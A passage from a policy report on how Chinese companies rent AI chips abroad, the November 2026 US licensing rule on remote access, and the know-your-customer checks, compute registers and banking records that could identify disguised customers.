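| Source of China's computing | Central estimate, H100-equivalents | Range |
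|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1.3 million |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips used remotely | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |

On these figures, renting adds about 56% to the chips in China and is the largest single source. A companion article from ChinaTalk estimated how many chips Chinese companies would need to train and run their models, and reached the same total of about 2.8 million. Its author said the estimate involved a lot of guesswork and that both estimates could be wrong in ways that cancel out. The match is also weak evidence about remote use, because the total could be right even if the split between sources was wrong. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, likewise estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips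 together make up almost half of China's AI computing.

No developer could use all of the million rented chips for one training run, because they are spread over many sites and owners. This is a better reason to doubt their value for large-scale training than the one ChinaTalk gave, which was the delay in reaching them from China. A reader replied to ChinaTalk that delay was not the obstacle, and that China's limits on sending user data abroad probably mattered more. The reader seems to be right about delay, which hardly matters to a job that runs for weeks. Alibaba and ByteDance have reportedly trained their latest models on rented chips.

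### The case for allowing rental

Nvidia argues that renting chips to Chinese companies keeps them dependent on American technology. American cloud companies are also investing more than $21 billion in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and Chinese customers have reserved much of the region's new capacity for five to seven years. If the United States forbade these contracts, data-centre owners might buy Chinese chips instead. Tan considers this a real long-term risk, although China currently has few chips to export.

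Critics reply that cheap access to the best chips helps Chinese developers catch up with the American companies that depend on the same hardware. They also see little sense in refusing to sell a company a chip and then letting it use the same chip from abroad. In its letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that commercial models trained this way could support China's armed forces.

Renting gives the United States some control that a sale would not. American agencies can legally collect information from US cloud providers about foreign customers, which might show them what Chinese developers are doing, though Tan says the value of this information is an open question. Washington could also cut off rented computing quickly in a crisis, whereas it can't take back a chip already in China. Tan points out that Washington can use this threat only once, and that using it early would push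 China to make more of its own chips. Washington would also have to know which accounts to close, and closing them would not recover models customers had already trained and copied home.

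## Setting and enforcing a limit on remote access

A government that wants to limit remote access has to decide how much use to allow, which customers count as outsiders, and which companies must turn them away. The United States made these choices in its November 2026 licensing rule. A coalition would have to make its own, probably for much smaller amounts of computing.

### Banning all use or only large-scale use

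The draft agreement would stop members from selling AI chips to non-members. That ban alone would not stop a non-member from renting a member's chips over a network, but those chips would be in monitored facilities, where inspectors would check the non-member's work like anyone else's. Members could go further by barring non-members from renting chips, or even from using AI models that run in member states.

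A complete ban on renting chips to non-members is the simplest rule to apply, because providers don't have to track each customer's total use. It would also give states a reason to join. However, a non-member that can't rent chips has more reason to make or smuggle its own, and inspectors would not see what those chips computed. Barring non-members from using models as well would affect far more users, including hospitals and schools that have nothing to do with AI development. The best argument for barring them is that a non-member could use a member's models to find better training methods, then apply those methods on its own unmonitored chips.

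Limiting how many chips a customer can use at once would leave small customers alone, but the limit would have to be low to protect the draft's cap on training. At 40% utilisation, 80 H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in a year, and a customer with 79 could reach it by running them slightly longer. It would be safer to limit total chip-hours. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 694,000 chip-hours at that utilisation, whether it lasts a week or three years, and providers already record chip-hours for billing.

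### Location, headquarters or ownership

Under a location test, the provider checks where the customer is connecting from. This is easy to automate, but a customer can easily evade it by routing its connection through another country or sending its engineers there. A headquarters test depends on where the customer, or the parent company at the top of its corporate group, is based. An ownership test depends on who holds the customer's shares, and needs a percentage of foreign ownership above which the customer counts as foreign. The table applies the three tests to four imaginary customers of a provider that must exclude Chinese companies, with the ownership limit set at 25%.

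| Customer | Location | Headquarters | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company | Allowed | Barred | Barred |
| Beijing office of a French company | Barred | Allowed | Allowed |
| Singapore company, 40% owned by a Shanghai company | Allowed | Allowed | Barred |
| Start-up whose Chinese founders moved its headquarters to Singapore | Allowed | Allowed | Barred if the test counts people as well as companies |

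The headquarters test is a reasonable compromise, since it covers subsidiaries without excluding every company that has a Chinese investor. But a company can move its headquarters, or sell a subsidiary to a friendly buyer, as may have happened with Megaspeed. An ownership test is harder to avoid that way, but providers would have to trace shareholders through several countries. A low ownership threshold would also exclude companies whose Chinese investors have no say in how the chips are used.

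### Which company has to check

Chip sellers are the easiest to regulate because there are few of them and the largest are American. But a seller deals with the buyer once and may never learn who is using the chips two years later. The data centre operator knows which company occupies the racks, though that company may be a reseller. The cloud company has the accounts and payment records and can cut a customer off, so it is best placed to enforce a limit. But it loses revenue whenever it cuts off a customer, and many cloud companies are outside the United States.

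A regulator can instead use contracts to pass the duty down the supply chain. The Biden administration tried this in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, buyers in certain transactions had to certify that they would not transfer chips outside a list of 18 places (the United States and close partners). Renting out access counted as a transfer. If a shipment took the total above 253 million TPP (about 16,000 H100s), the US government had to receive the certificate before the first export. The government never enforced the rule, so nobody knows how many buyers would have complied.

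### From the 2009 opinion to a licensing rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, decided in January 2009 that providing computing capacity over a network was not subject to its regulations, and reaffirmed this in 2014. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the bureau considered it an export to ship hardware abroad or make software available for download there. The bureau did not consider it an export to let a foreigner use software on an American server, as long as the user received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

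The chip controls of October 2022 did not change this position. *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* (2023), from the Washington think tank CNAS, warned that Chinese companies might turn to foreign clouds if the chips available at home fell far enough behind. In 2025 the bureau issued guidance that providing chips to train AI models could require a licence if the models might serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The guidance gave providers a reason to refuse some customers but did not limit renting in general.

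The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The bill would give the bureau a broader power to regulate remote access directly. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than where the item is. The Commerce Secretary would first have to determine that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the bill could cover software services as well as rented machines, so it might also apply to the use of AI models. The bill went to the Senate Banking Committee and does not appear to have reached a vote in the Senate. Baker McKenzie thought it might pass there by unanimous consent, a quick procedure that a single senator can block.

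A more modest bill followed in June. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) describes the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. This would help companies that already want to report a customer, but it would not require any company to look for misuse.

*US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in August the bureau was still working out how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips abroad. The Chinese model Kimi K3 had drawn attention to the practice. Three months later the bureau issued its licensing rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026. It is an "interim final" rule, so the government could enforce it before hearing from the public. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) notes that agencies often reserve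 this procedure for emergencies. Comments are open until 19 January 2027.

### What the November rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts remote access through a licence requirement on the chips, although some press summaries described it as treating remote access as an export. Anyone who exports or re-exports advanced chips, or transfers them within a foreign country, needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use the chips to give certain companies a significant amount of computing power. The rule covers companies with headquarters in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, a group of more than 20 that includes China. It also covers companies anywhere whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there, so a Chinese company can't avoid the rule by renting through a subsidiary in Singapore.

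A significant amount means more than 12,000,000 TPP. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that this threshold applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones. Data centres are linked if their operators have networked them to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The law firm advises operators with several sites to consider whether the bureau would count them together, and whether to keep Chinese customers' computing separate from everyone else's.

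In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it from deliberate ignorance. A seller therefore can't avoid the rule by asking no questions, but one who makes proper enquiries and believes a good lie probably has a defence. The test applies when the chips change hands. If a data centre starts serving Chinese companies later, its owner, its operator or whoever makes the transfer must get a licence at that point, because US export law counts a change of use within a foreign country as a transfer. The rule also covers chips that another manufacturer has built into its own servers, because the usual exemption for foreign goods with little American content does not apply.

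Data centres that already served Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Those that continue without one may "face future export restrictions". The 90 days are long enough for the 15,000 Blackwell chips that Tencent uses through a Japanese provider to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, which would take about 12 weeks at 40% utilisation.

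The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as software that chooses products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. The bureau considers these less of a threat to national security. The exception is hard to enforce because it depends on what the chips are doing. ByteDance, which owns TikTok's Chinese sister app Douyin, could plausibly need thousands of chips for recommendations, and the same chips could train a language model at night. To check, someone would have to inspect the work or infer it from power use and network traffic, and inference is unreliable when a customer is trying to hide what it is running.

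A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries. Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, as long as the exporter files reports, which Stan describes as monthly. This part targets physical smuggling, because the bureau considers chips more likely to be diverted from the named countries than from most others.

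### What 12 million TPP allows

An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is:

990 × 16 = 15,840

The threshold is therefore 12,000,000 ÷ 15,840, or about 758 H100s. A Blackwell counts as about 2.3 H100s, so around 330 Blackwells would reach it. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s perform about 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second and reach 10^24 FLOP in 38 days.

Using 8-bit numbers would roughly halve that time to 19 days without changing the chip's TPP, because the chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long. A customer just under the threshold would need about a year to reach 10^25 FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10^26.

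The threshold suits the rule's purpose of stopping Chinese companies from training advanced models on American chips. It is low enough to catch all the large deals that journalists have uncovered. Even the smallest, INF Tech's use of 2,300 Blackwells in Indonesia, was about seven times the threshold. But it would be far too high for the draft agreement, which allows only 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. If a coalition copied the American threshold without inspecting the work, every non-member could complete nine or ten forbidden runs a year at each site.

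It also matters whose use counts towards the total. The introduction to the rule refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. If each customer had its own allowance, a data centre could serve ten Chinese companies with 700 H100s each without ever needing a licence. A cautious operator would add the companies' use together.

### Customers spread over several sites

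A customer can also stay below the threshold by renting from several unconnected data centres. The figures in the table are for 750 H100s (just under 12 million TPP) at each site, running at 40% utilisation. They don't account for the computation that the customer would waste by training over slow links.

| Unlinked sites | H100s in total | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
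| 1 | 750 | 39 days | 10.6 years |
| 10 | 7,500 | 4 days | 13 months |
| 100 | 75,000 | 9 hours | 39 days |

Low-communication training makes it practical to split a training run across at least a few sites. Commercial data centres can easily buy links as fast as those Google used to train a model across four American regions. A run split across ten sites would probably lose little efficiency, while one split across a hundred would lose much more.

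The bureau could argue that a customer who trains one model across ten sites has linked them, but the definition concerns how the facilities are networked, and here the customer's software would link them. If the ten sites belonged to ten companies, each would see an ordinary customer below the threshold, and none would have the knowledge that triggers the licence requirement. To detect the arrangement, someone would have to add up the customer's rentals across all the companies.

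Splitting works less well for preserving China's access as a whole. King's lower estimate of the computing that Chinese companies rent is 670,000 H100-equivalents, which would take almost 900 sites of this size. But inference is easy to split, so a company could run its chatbot across dozens of small foreign sites and keep its large clusters in China for training. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that Chinese developers may move training home and run their models abroad.

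### Data centres on American soil

The rule restricts exporting chips to foreign data centres and transferring them within foreign countries. It doesn't cover a chip shipped from a warehouse in Texas to a data centre in Virginia, so a Chinese company can still rent that chip.

*U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026) cites an estimate by the Center for Technology and Statecraft that American sites provide about 13% of China's remote access to US chips. The center attributes most of this to ByteDance, which it expects to be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 Blackwells (range 10,000 to 200,000) from American cloud companies by the end of 2026. If the central figure is right and ByteDance could use all of these chips together, it would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in three weeks.

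SemiAnalysis expects Chinese spending on computing in US data centres to reach tens of billions of dollars by the end of 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the center's estimate, since 60,000 Blackwells would cost only about $2.4 billion a year at $2 per H100-hour. The larger figure may include multi-year contracts. It is also unclear how much of this computing goes into Chinese AI. ByteDance still owns 19.9% of TikTok's American business, and some of the chips may be used to recommend videos to Americans.

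The gap could grow as the rule makes foreign data centres harder to use. But Chinese companies may be reluctant to move all their work to the United States because the American government might monitor it. Some American officials might be content to see them come because of the chance to do so.

The Remote Access Security Act could close most of this gap because its definition does not depend on which country the chips are in. It would cover engineers who log in from Beijing, but it might still miss a Chinese company's Californian subsidiary, which may not count as a foreign person if its staff log in from California. The definition would also exclude someone who travelled to the data centre and worked on site, whereas the November rule would cover that person's employer if the data centre was abroad and large enough.

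### Arguments over the rule

Supporters of a limit want to end what Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the Cloud Security Act, described as "renting what they can't buy". The Bureau of Industry and Security calls the rule a logical extension of existing controls, and warns that models trained on rented chips could help develop weapons or carry out cyber-attacks. Jensen Huang unintentionally gave this argument some support on 3 December, when he told senators there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and having them. He also called remote access "a feature of the last policy", meaning that the government had allowed it on purpose.

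The industry's main complaint is that companies invested on the strength of an opinion that had stood for 17 years, and data-centre owners signed long contracts. Some of what the bureau wrote about the legality of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies is "contestable", according to Morrison Foerster. If the bureau's view prevailed, a provider could be in legal trouble for contracts it had thought legal when it signed them.

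The immediate costs seem large. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. It also reports that banks put related loans on hold and that Nvidia told its partners to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries. Much of this business may only be delayed while companies apply for licences, so it is too early to count it as lost.

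The five countries that now face licence requirements have their own reasons to object. An Indonesian telecoms company needs a licence for chips that an American cloud company could install in the same city with only a monthly report from the exporter. This favours American companies even when no Chinese customer is involved. The bureau has also threatened countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, tighter export controls and sanctions on the companies responsible. Washington sees some threat as necessary because its inspectors depend on the host government's cooperation. But Malaysia or Thailand may be less willing to cooperate with a rule that it did not help write and that costs it investment. A treaty would have an advantage here because the host states would have agreed to the limits and inspections.

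### Who will enforce it

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen the bureau issue a rule it had not written. But the bureau has to process the licences, answer companies' questions and investigate violations, only months after it began mapping who was renting what.

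Regular reporting under the rule will have gaps. The reports for the five countries cover chips going to American companies, which are probably the least likely to hide a Chinese customer. A Japanese provider that decides it is below the threshold may not report anything. The rule therefore relies heavily on companies to investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership.

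The bureau's strongest penalty is to cut an operator off from new chips. This would seriously hurt a growing cloud company, because the world's stock of AI chips is expanding so fast that the company would soon fall far behind its competitors. It would matter much less to a shell company that exists to serve one customer, since a customer with a large cluster may finish training its model before the bureau discovers the violation. Prosecutors could still bring charges, but only against people they can reach.

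Smugglers and their customers can also move. Kondi (2026) found in *Covert Compute*, a study for C4ADS, that China has repeatedly exploited poor coordination between jurisdictions to obtain restricted chips. Konstantin Pilz, founder of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, told Rogelberg that smuggling networks will probably shift from Southeast Asia to Japan, Taiwan and Europe. The remote-access part of the rule also applies there, but the broader licence requirement for the five countries does not. After the rule took effect, SemiAnalysis still expected Chinese companies to double their leasing of overseas data centres between 2026 and 2029.

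The rule's effect will depend largely on how many licences the government grants. Officials decide applications case by case, with no presumption of refusal, so they could approve most of them without changing the rule. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 analysis of US technology controls, considers both strict enforcement and a transactional approach to China, but calls something in between more likely. Under a transactional approach, Washington might approve rentals in return for Chinese concessions on trade. A limit that one government can waive in a negotiation may be a useful bargaining tool, but other states could not rely on it to restrain AI training.

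## Finding out who is really using the chips

Re-running a job and matching every number shows a verifier what ran but not whom it ran for, because the computation is the same whether the order came from Singapore or Beijing. To learn whom it ran for, the verifier has to follow business records from the job to the account that started it, then to the company that signed the contract, and then to the company's owners and whoever receives the finished model. Someone can stay hidden by breaking any one of these links.

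### Checking a large customer

In a know-your-customer check, a provider establishes who a customer is and who owns and controls it. Banks have long had to run these checks. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) adapts them for companies that rent out AI chips.

The provider first checks the customer's legal identity. It collects the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered office, tax number and list of directors, then compares them with government registries. It shouldn't rely on the documents alone. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) mentions websites that claimed to use neural networks to generate convincing photos of fake identity cards, and warns that the same technique could produce fake business documents. Egan and Heim also want to be sure that the customer is a legal entity and not an AI system renting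 chips for itself.

A properly registered company can still be a front, so the provider also has to identify its owners. Under the US definition that Egan and Heim use, a beneficial owner is anyone who owns at least 25% of a company, directly or indirectly, or has substantial control over it. Suppose a Shanghai company owns 60% of a holding company in Dubai, which owns 40% of a customer in Singapore. The Shanghai company's indirect share is 0.6 × 0.4 = 24%, just below the threshold. But it controls the holding company and therefore 40% of the votes in the customer, which may be enough to run the customer if the other shareholders are small. The Shanghai company should then count as a beneficial owner under the "substantial control" test, but to establish this the provider would need to see shareholder agreements that the customer may not volunteer.

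Whether US export controls require a licence can depend on where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Sellers have been unsure when this test applies. In November 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security began requiring a licence to sell advanced chips to a Chinese group's foreign subsidiaries. It later moved that requirement into the AI Diffusion Rule, then announced that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements. Exporters asked whether the older requirement still applied, and in May 2026 the bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it did.

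The provider then asks where the customer's money comes from. Egan and Heim would treat an unclear source as a sign of high risk, and the provider might cut off a customer who could not explain it. Megaspeed would have had trouble answering, since it has never explained how it paid for billions of dollars' worth of chips.

The customer also has to state what it will use the chips for and name anyone it will sublet them to. Providers can't easily verify the stated purpose without looking at the customer's work, which Confidential Computing can prevent, but they can compare it with the order. A company that says it will run a small chatbot but orders a thousand tightly connected chips for three months should have to explain why.

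The order also sets an expected number of chip-hours, but this doesn't reveal the size of the planned training run. Egan and Heim note that developing a model may take two to four times as much computing as the final run, because developers experiment first. A customer planning a run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which the draft agreement would allow under supervision, might honestly order enough chip-hours for 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP.

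Finally, the provider repeats the check when the contract grows or the customer's use changes, for example from running a model to training one. Egan and Heim suggest warnings when a customer has used 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cutting off anyone who reaches it without passing the check. If the threshold were 10^24 FLOP, a customer running 600 H100s at 40% utilisation would trigger the warnings after 24 and 39 days and reach the threshold after 48.

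The number of customers that providers must check depends heavily on the threshold. Egan and Heim proposed setting it at roughly the amount of computing used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. Only a handful of developers used that much in 2023, and orders of that size usually involve a sales team that already wants to know who will pay. A run at the draft agreement's limit costs about $1.4 million in chip rental, so providers would have to check many more customers, most of whom they know much less about.

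### What governments have asked for

In January 2024 the US government proposed to make part of this procedure compulsory. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) compared this with the identification programmes banks have long run. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have needed such programmes too, according to the National Law Review. The proposal drew on a 2021 order against hackers and a 2023 order on AI, so it covered far more than large AI customers.

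i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, objected to the rule, citing "grave concerns" about the privacy of personal and commercial information. The think tank ITIF supported the aim, but its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) argued that the rule would be ineffective, make American providers less competitive and create new privacy risks. The argument about competitiveness is strongest when one country acts alone, because customers can move to a foreign provider with fewer checks. It would be weaker if a coalition of countries with most of the world's chips adopted the same checks. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025.

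The Bureau of Industry and Security also publishes a list of warning signs, or "red flags", for companies that sell controlled goods. Long-standing examples include customers who are reluctant to say what a product is for, whose business doesn't fit the product, or who offer cash for an expensive item that buyers normally finance. A red flag doesn't prohibit a sale, but a seller who ignores one will find it hard to plead ignorance later. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* records that the bureau added a 28th red flag, for companies that rent out computing, in January 2025. This red flag was part of the Diffusion Rule, most of which the bureau rescinded in November 2026.

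The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) made it possible to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China with a licence, and it sets more specific conditions. The exporter must describe how the Chinese buyer will keep out prohibited remote users, such as military and intelligence bodies. It must also list any intended remote users who are in one of eight places, including China, Russia and Iran, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. A buyer that rents out the chips needs the bureau's approval to pass model weights trained on them to anyone not disclosed in the licence application, and it may not give prohibited users remote access to a model trained on the chips.

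The condition on weights is useful because a customer list alone would miss someone who never logs in but receives the finished model. However, most of the information comes from the buyer through the exporter. The bureau says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of it by whatever methods it considers appropriate, but American officials can't freely inspect a data centre in China. The rule also sets no schedule for updating the list of users, so the list could be out of date within weeks. Elsewhere, the US government has negotiated stricter customer checks country by country or deal by deal, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026).

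### Records inside the facility

Once a customer starts work, the provider can compare records of its activity with what the customer said. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) notes that cloud companies already keep billing addresses, card details, access times, device identifiers and users' IP addresses. Someone between the provider and the real user can weaken each kind of evidence.

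| Record | What it can show | How an intermediary weakens it |
|---|---|---|
| Account and administrator logs | Which login started a job, when and from which device | A reseller's staff may start the job for someone else |
| Connection origins | The last network the user came through | A relay hides the networks before it |
| Payment records | Which company and bank paid | A reseller or affiliate may pay |
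| Data coming in | How much arrived, when and from where | The data may come from ordinary cloud storage or on disks |
| Model weights going out | Who first received the finished model | The recipient can pass on a copy |

The logs are most useful for linking a job to a person. If a verifier has re-run a suspicious job, the logs can show which administrator started it, and inspectors can then interview that person. The operator could edit the logs before handing them over, so it should regularly give the verifier commitments to them, as it does for the record of the work.

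Data transfers are harder to interpret. Seferis and Fist use the standard estimate that training takes six operations per parameter for each token. A model with 100 billion parameters could therefore process about 1.7 trillion tokens in a run of 10^24 FLOP. At four bytes per token, the training text would be 6.7 terabytes, and the finished weights would be 200 gigabytes. At 1 gigabit per second, the text would take about 15 hours to arrive and the weights 27 minutes to leave. A company moving its archives or making backups could easily produce the same traffic.

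Where a model's weights go after training may be the best evidence of who benefits. A Singapore company might employ local engineers, pay its own bills and use no foreign connections, yet send every finished model to Beijing. If the provider sees a large transfer to an unexpected recipient, it can ask what the customer sent. The provider would see much less if the user left the weights in place and only sent prompts to the model.

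A single clue is rarely enough to show that a customer is a front for a barred company. Suppose that one large customer in 200 is a front, and that logins from the barred country appear for 80% of fronts and 10% of honest customers, some of whom have staff who travel. Such logins multiply the odds that a customer is a front by eight, but the probability is still only about 4%. If payments also trace back to that country, which happens for 60% of fronts and 5% of honest customers, the odds rise by another factor of 12 and the probability reaches 33%, which is high enough to justify investigating the customer but not accusing it.

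This calculation assumes that the two clues are independent, but a single reseller can hide the customer's identity, connections and payments from the provider. A provider that sees nothing suspicious in any of the three may therefore have learned nothing about the customer. The natural remedy is to require resellers to run the same checks and tell the provider who their customers are.

### One customer, four providers

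A customer can also split its business among several providers so that none of them sees its full size. Suppose a Chinese-owned firm rents 600 H100s from each of four providers, which keeps it below the November rule's threshold of about 758 H100s at each one. The table shows what a register combining the providers' reports would add, assuming 40% utilisation.

| | Each provider | Combined register |
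|---|---|---|
| H100s | 600 | 2,400 |
| Total processing performance | 9.5 million | 38 million |
| Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | 48 days | 12 days |
| Chip-hours used in 12 days | 174,000 | 694,000 |

If the firm trained one model across the four sites without losing efficiency, it could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP without any provider seeing more than a quarter of the chip-hours. Officials could see the total in the register, but they would also need a rule that applies to that total, and the November rule might not when the four providers are unlinked.

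Seferis and Fist propose a way to search such a register. Providers would report any sufficiently large job to a central body, with an identifier in place of the customer's name. A program would add up each customer's consecutive jobs, in case the customer was passing a partly trained model from one job to the next. It would also add up simultaneous jobs that exchanged more than a set amount of data. Inspectors would investigate further if the total exceeded the legal limit, or if the combined speed was high enough to train a frontier model within about three years.

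Seferis and Fist suggest reporting jobs of 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the limit, to catch a run of 10^26. The draft agreement's limit is 10^24 FLOP, so the same ratio would mean reporting jobs of 10^22 FLOP, which cost about $14,000 in rented H100s. At 40% utilisation, the rule on speed would apply to customers with more than about 26 H100s, rather than about 2,600 under the higher limit. The register would then have to include university laboratories and small start-ups as well as the leading AI companies.

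Adding up only the jobs that exchange data is risky. Seferis and Fist argue that training jobs normally have no reason to exchange data with the outside world, so any that do will stand out. But a training job disguised as a chatbot would seem to have one. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that the sites training INTELLECT-1 exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes, and that developers could vary the interval to hide the pattern. Rahman and Tajdari warn that the whole defence fails if customers can disguise training as something else without providers noticing.

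It would be safer to count all of a customer's chips, whatever they seem to be doing. A customer can disguise training as inference, but it can't use fewer chip-hours than the work requires, and the provider bills for every chip-hour. Counting all the chips would cause more false alarms, because every company with a popular chatbot would exceed the limit and have to show what its chips were doing.

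The register also has to link the four customers to the same firm, which is harder if the firm uses four subsidiaries with different names. Suppose two of them declare the same parent, and the parent's bank account pays for a third's chips. A search by name finds no customer with more than 600 chips, a search by parent finds 1,200, and adding the bank account brings the total to 1,800. The fourth subsidiary stays unlinked unless it shares a director, an administrator or something else with the others. Looser matching finds more connections but also links unrelated companies, because many use the same accountants and registered addresses.

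### Who could hold the register

Cloud companies could share the information among themselves, but competitors who exchange customer details risk breaking antitrust law. Egan and Heim think a carefully designed scheme could avoid this, since American regulators have said that sharing information about cyber threats is unlikely to be a problem. They suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic technique that lets two companies find their shared customers without revealing the rest of their lists. The technique works only if both companies have recorded the same identifier for a customer, and they would still have to add up each shared customer's chips.

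A government agency could compel providers to report and could compare their reports with tax and company records. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further, proposing that providers log all use under verified identities and that regulators inspect the logs. The logs would give officials a detailed record of who was doing what with AI, and some governments would be tempted to use it against journalists or political opponents.

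Even a register that contained only totals would reveal valuable secrets. If a company's use jumped from 5,000 to 50,000 H100s, a competitor could infer that the company had started training a new model. Publishing the figures months later would protect the secret, but the company could finish its training run in 12 days, so whoever holds the register needs reports at least weekly. Having such recent figures in the register makes a leak more damaging.

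Replacing names with codes hides customers' identities less well than it appears to. If the code is a plain hash of a nine-digit tax number, anyone with the register can hash all one billion possible numbers and see which ones match. Mixing a secret key into the hash prevents this, but whoever holds the key can still identify every customer.

In a coalition led by rivals, neither side would want the other to hold its customers' names. Each member could keep its own register and send the inspectorate only a code and a compute total for each customer. The inspectorate would ask for a name when a total passed the limit. To check whether a member had left customers out, inspectors could compare its register with the compute accounts, because the chip-hours sold to all customers should add up to what the facility supplied. Customers who rented in several countries would need the same code everywhere,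 so the members would have to agree on who issued the codes.

### Insiders and banks

People inside these companies often know what the records don't show. An account manager may know that the real customer never attends meetings, and an engineer may take instructions from a company that isn't named in the contract. Insiders have exposed some Chinese use of restricted chips, including iFlytek's rental of A100s.

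Egan and Heim suggest paying for such reports, as the United States does for reports of money laundering under a law that Congress strengthened in December 2022. A reward could matter a great deal to someone who expects to lose their job for reporting. It would also attract mistaken or malicious reports, so investigators would need to check each one against the logs and payments. Staff in another country might need protection from their own government as well as their employer, and a foreign reward scheme can't easily provide that.

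Banks can sometimes see connections that cloud companies can't. At $2 per chip-hour, renting 2,400 H100s costs about $3.5 million a month. If a parent company splits that money among four subsidiaries that rent from different providers, each provider sees an ordinary payment, but a bank that handles the parent's account may see all four transfers. Banks report suspicious activity to national financial intelligence units. The Egmont Group, which helps these units share intelligence, has 166 members, according to Egan and Heim.

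Governments would have to tell banks what to look for. In August 2023, the international list of high-risk countries that banks use contained only North Korea, Iran and Myanmar, so a transfer from Shanghai to a Malaysian data centre would not have stood out. A large company can also settle debts between its own subsidiaries without sending a payment that an outside bank could recognise.

The financial rules keep changing, and an AI agreement that relied on them would have the same gaps. Egan and Heim hoped that shell companies would become less useful once companies registered in the United States had to report their owners, starting in January 2024. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States. Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reported that the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) has since withdrawn a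 six-year-old plan to collect identifying information on much smaller cross-border transfers. In November 2026 FinCEN proposed changing how often banks must collect details of a business customer's owners, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026).

### How well such checks work

Nobody seems to have published measurements of how often cloud companies' checks identify a disguised customer. Seferis and Fist argue that their method would work under stated assumptions, including that fewer than ten providers could host a frontier training run, but they did not test it on real or simulated customers. The assumption about providers is reasonable for the largest models but not for runs of 10^24 FLOP, which a small cloud company with a thousand chips could host.

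The evidence from banking is mostly about whether banks comply. Egan and Heim report that American regulators failed to enforce reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985 and that few banks met them. In 1985 the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, and reporting rose sharply across the industry. Customers also became more evasive. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, so some customers split their money across several days or accounts, and Congress eventually made such splitting a crime.

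This suggests that penalties matter more than the wording of the rule, and that customers will quickly learn any published threshold. It doesn't show how much money laundering the reports prevented. A bank that fears a fine may report anything unusual, which raises the number of reports without necessarily catching more criminals.

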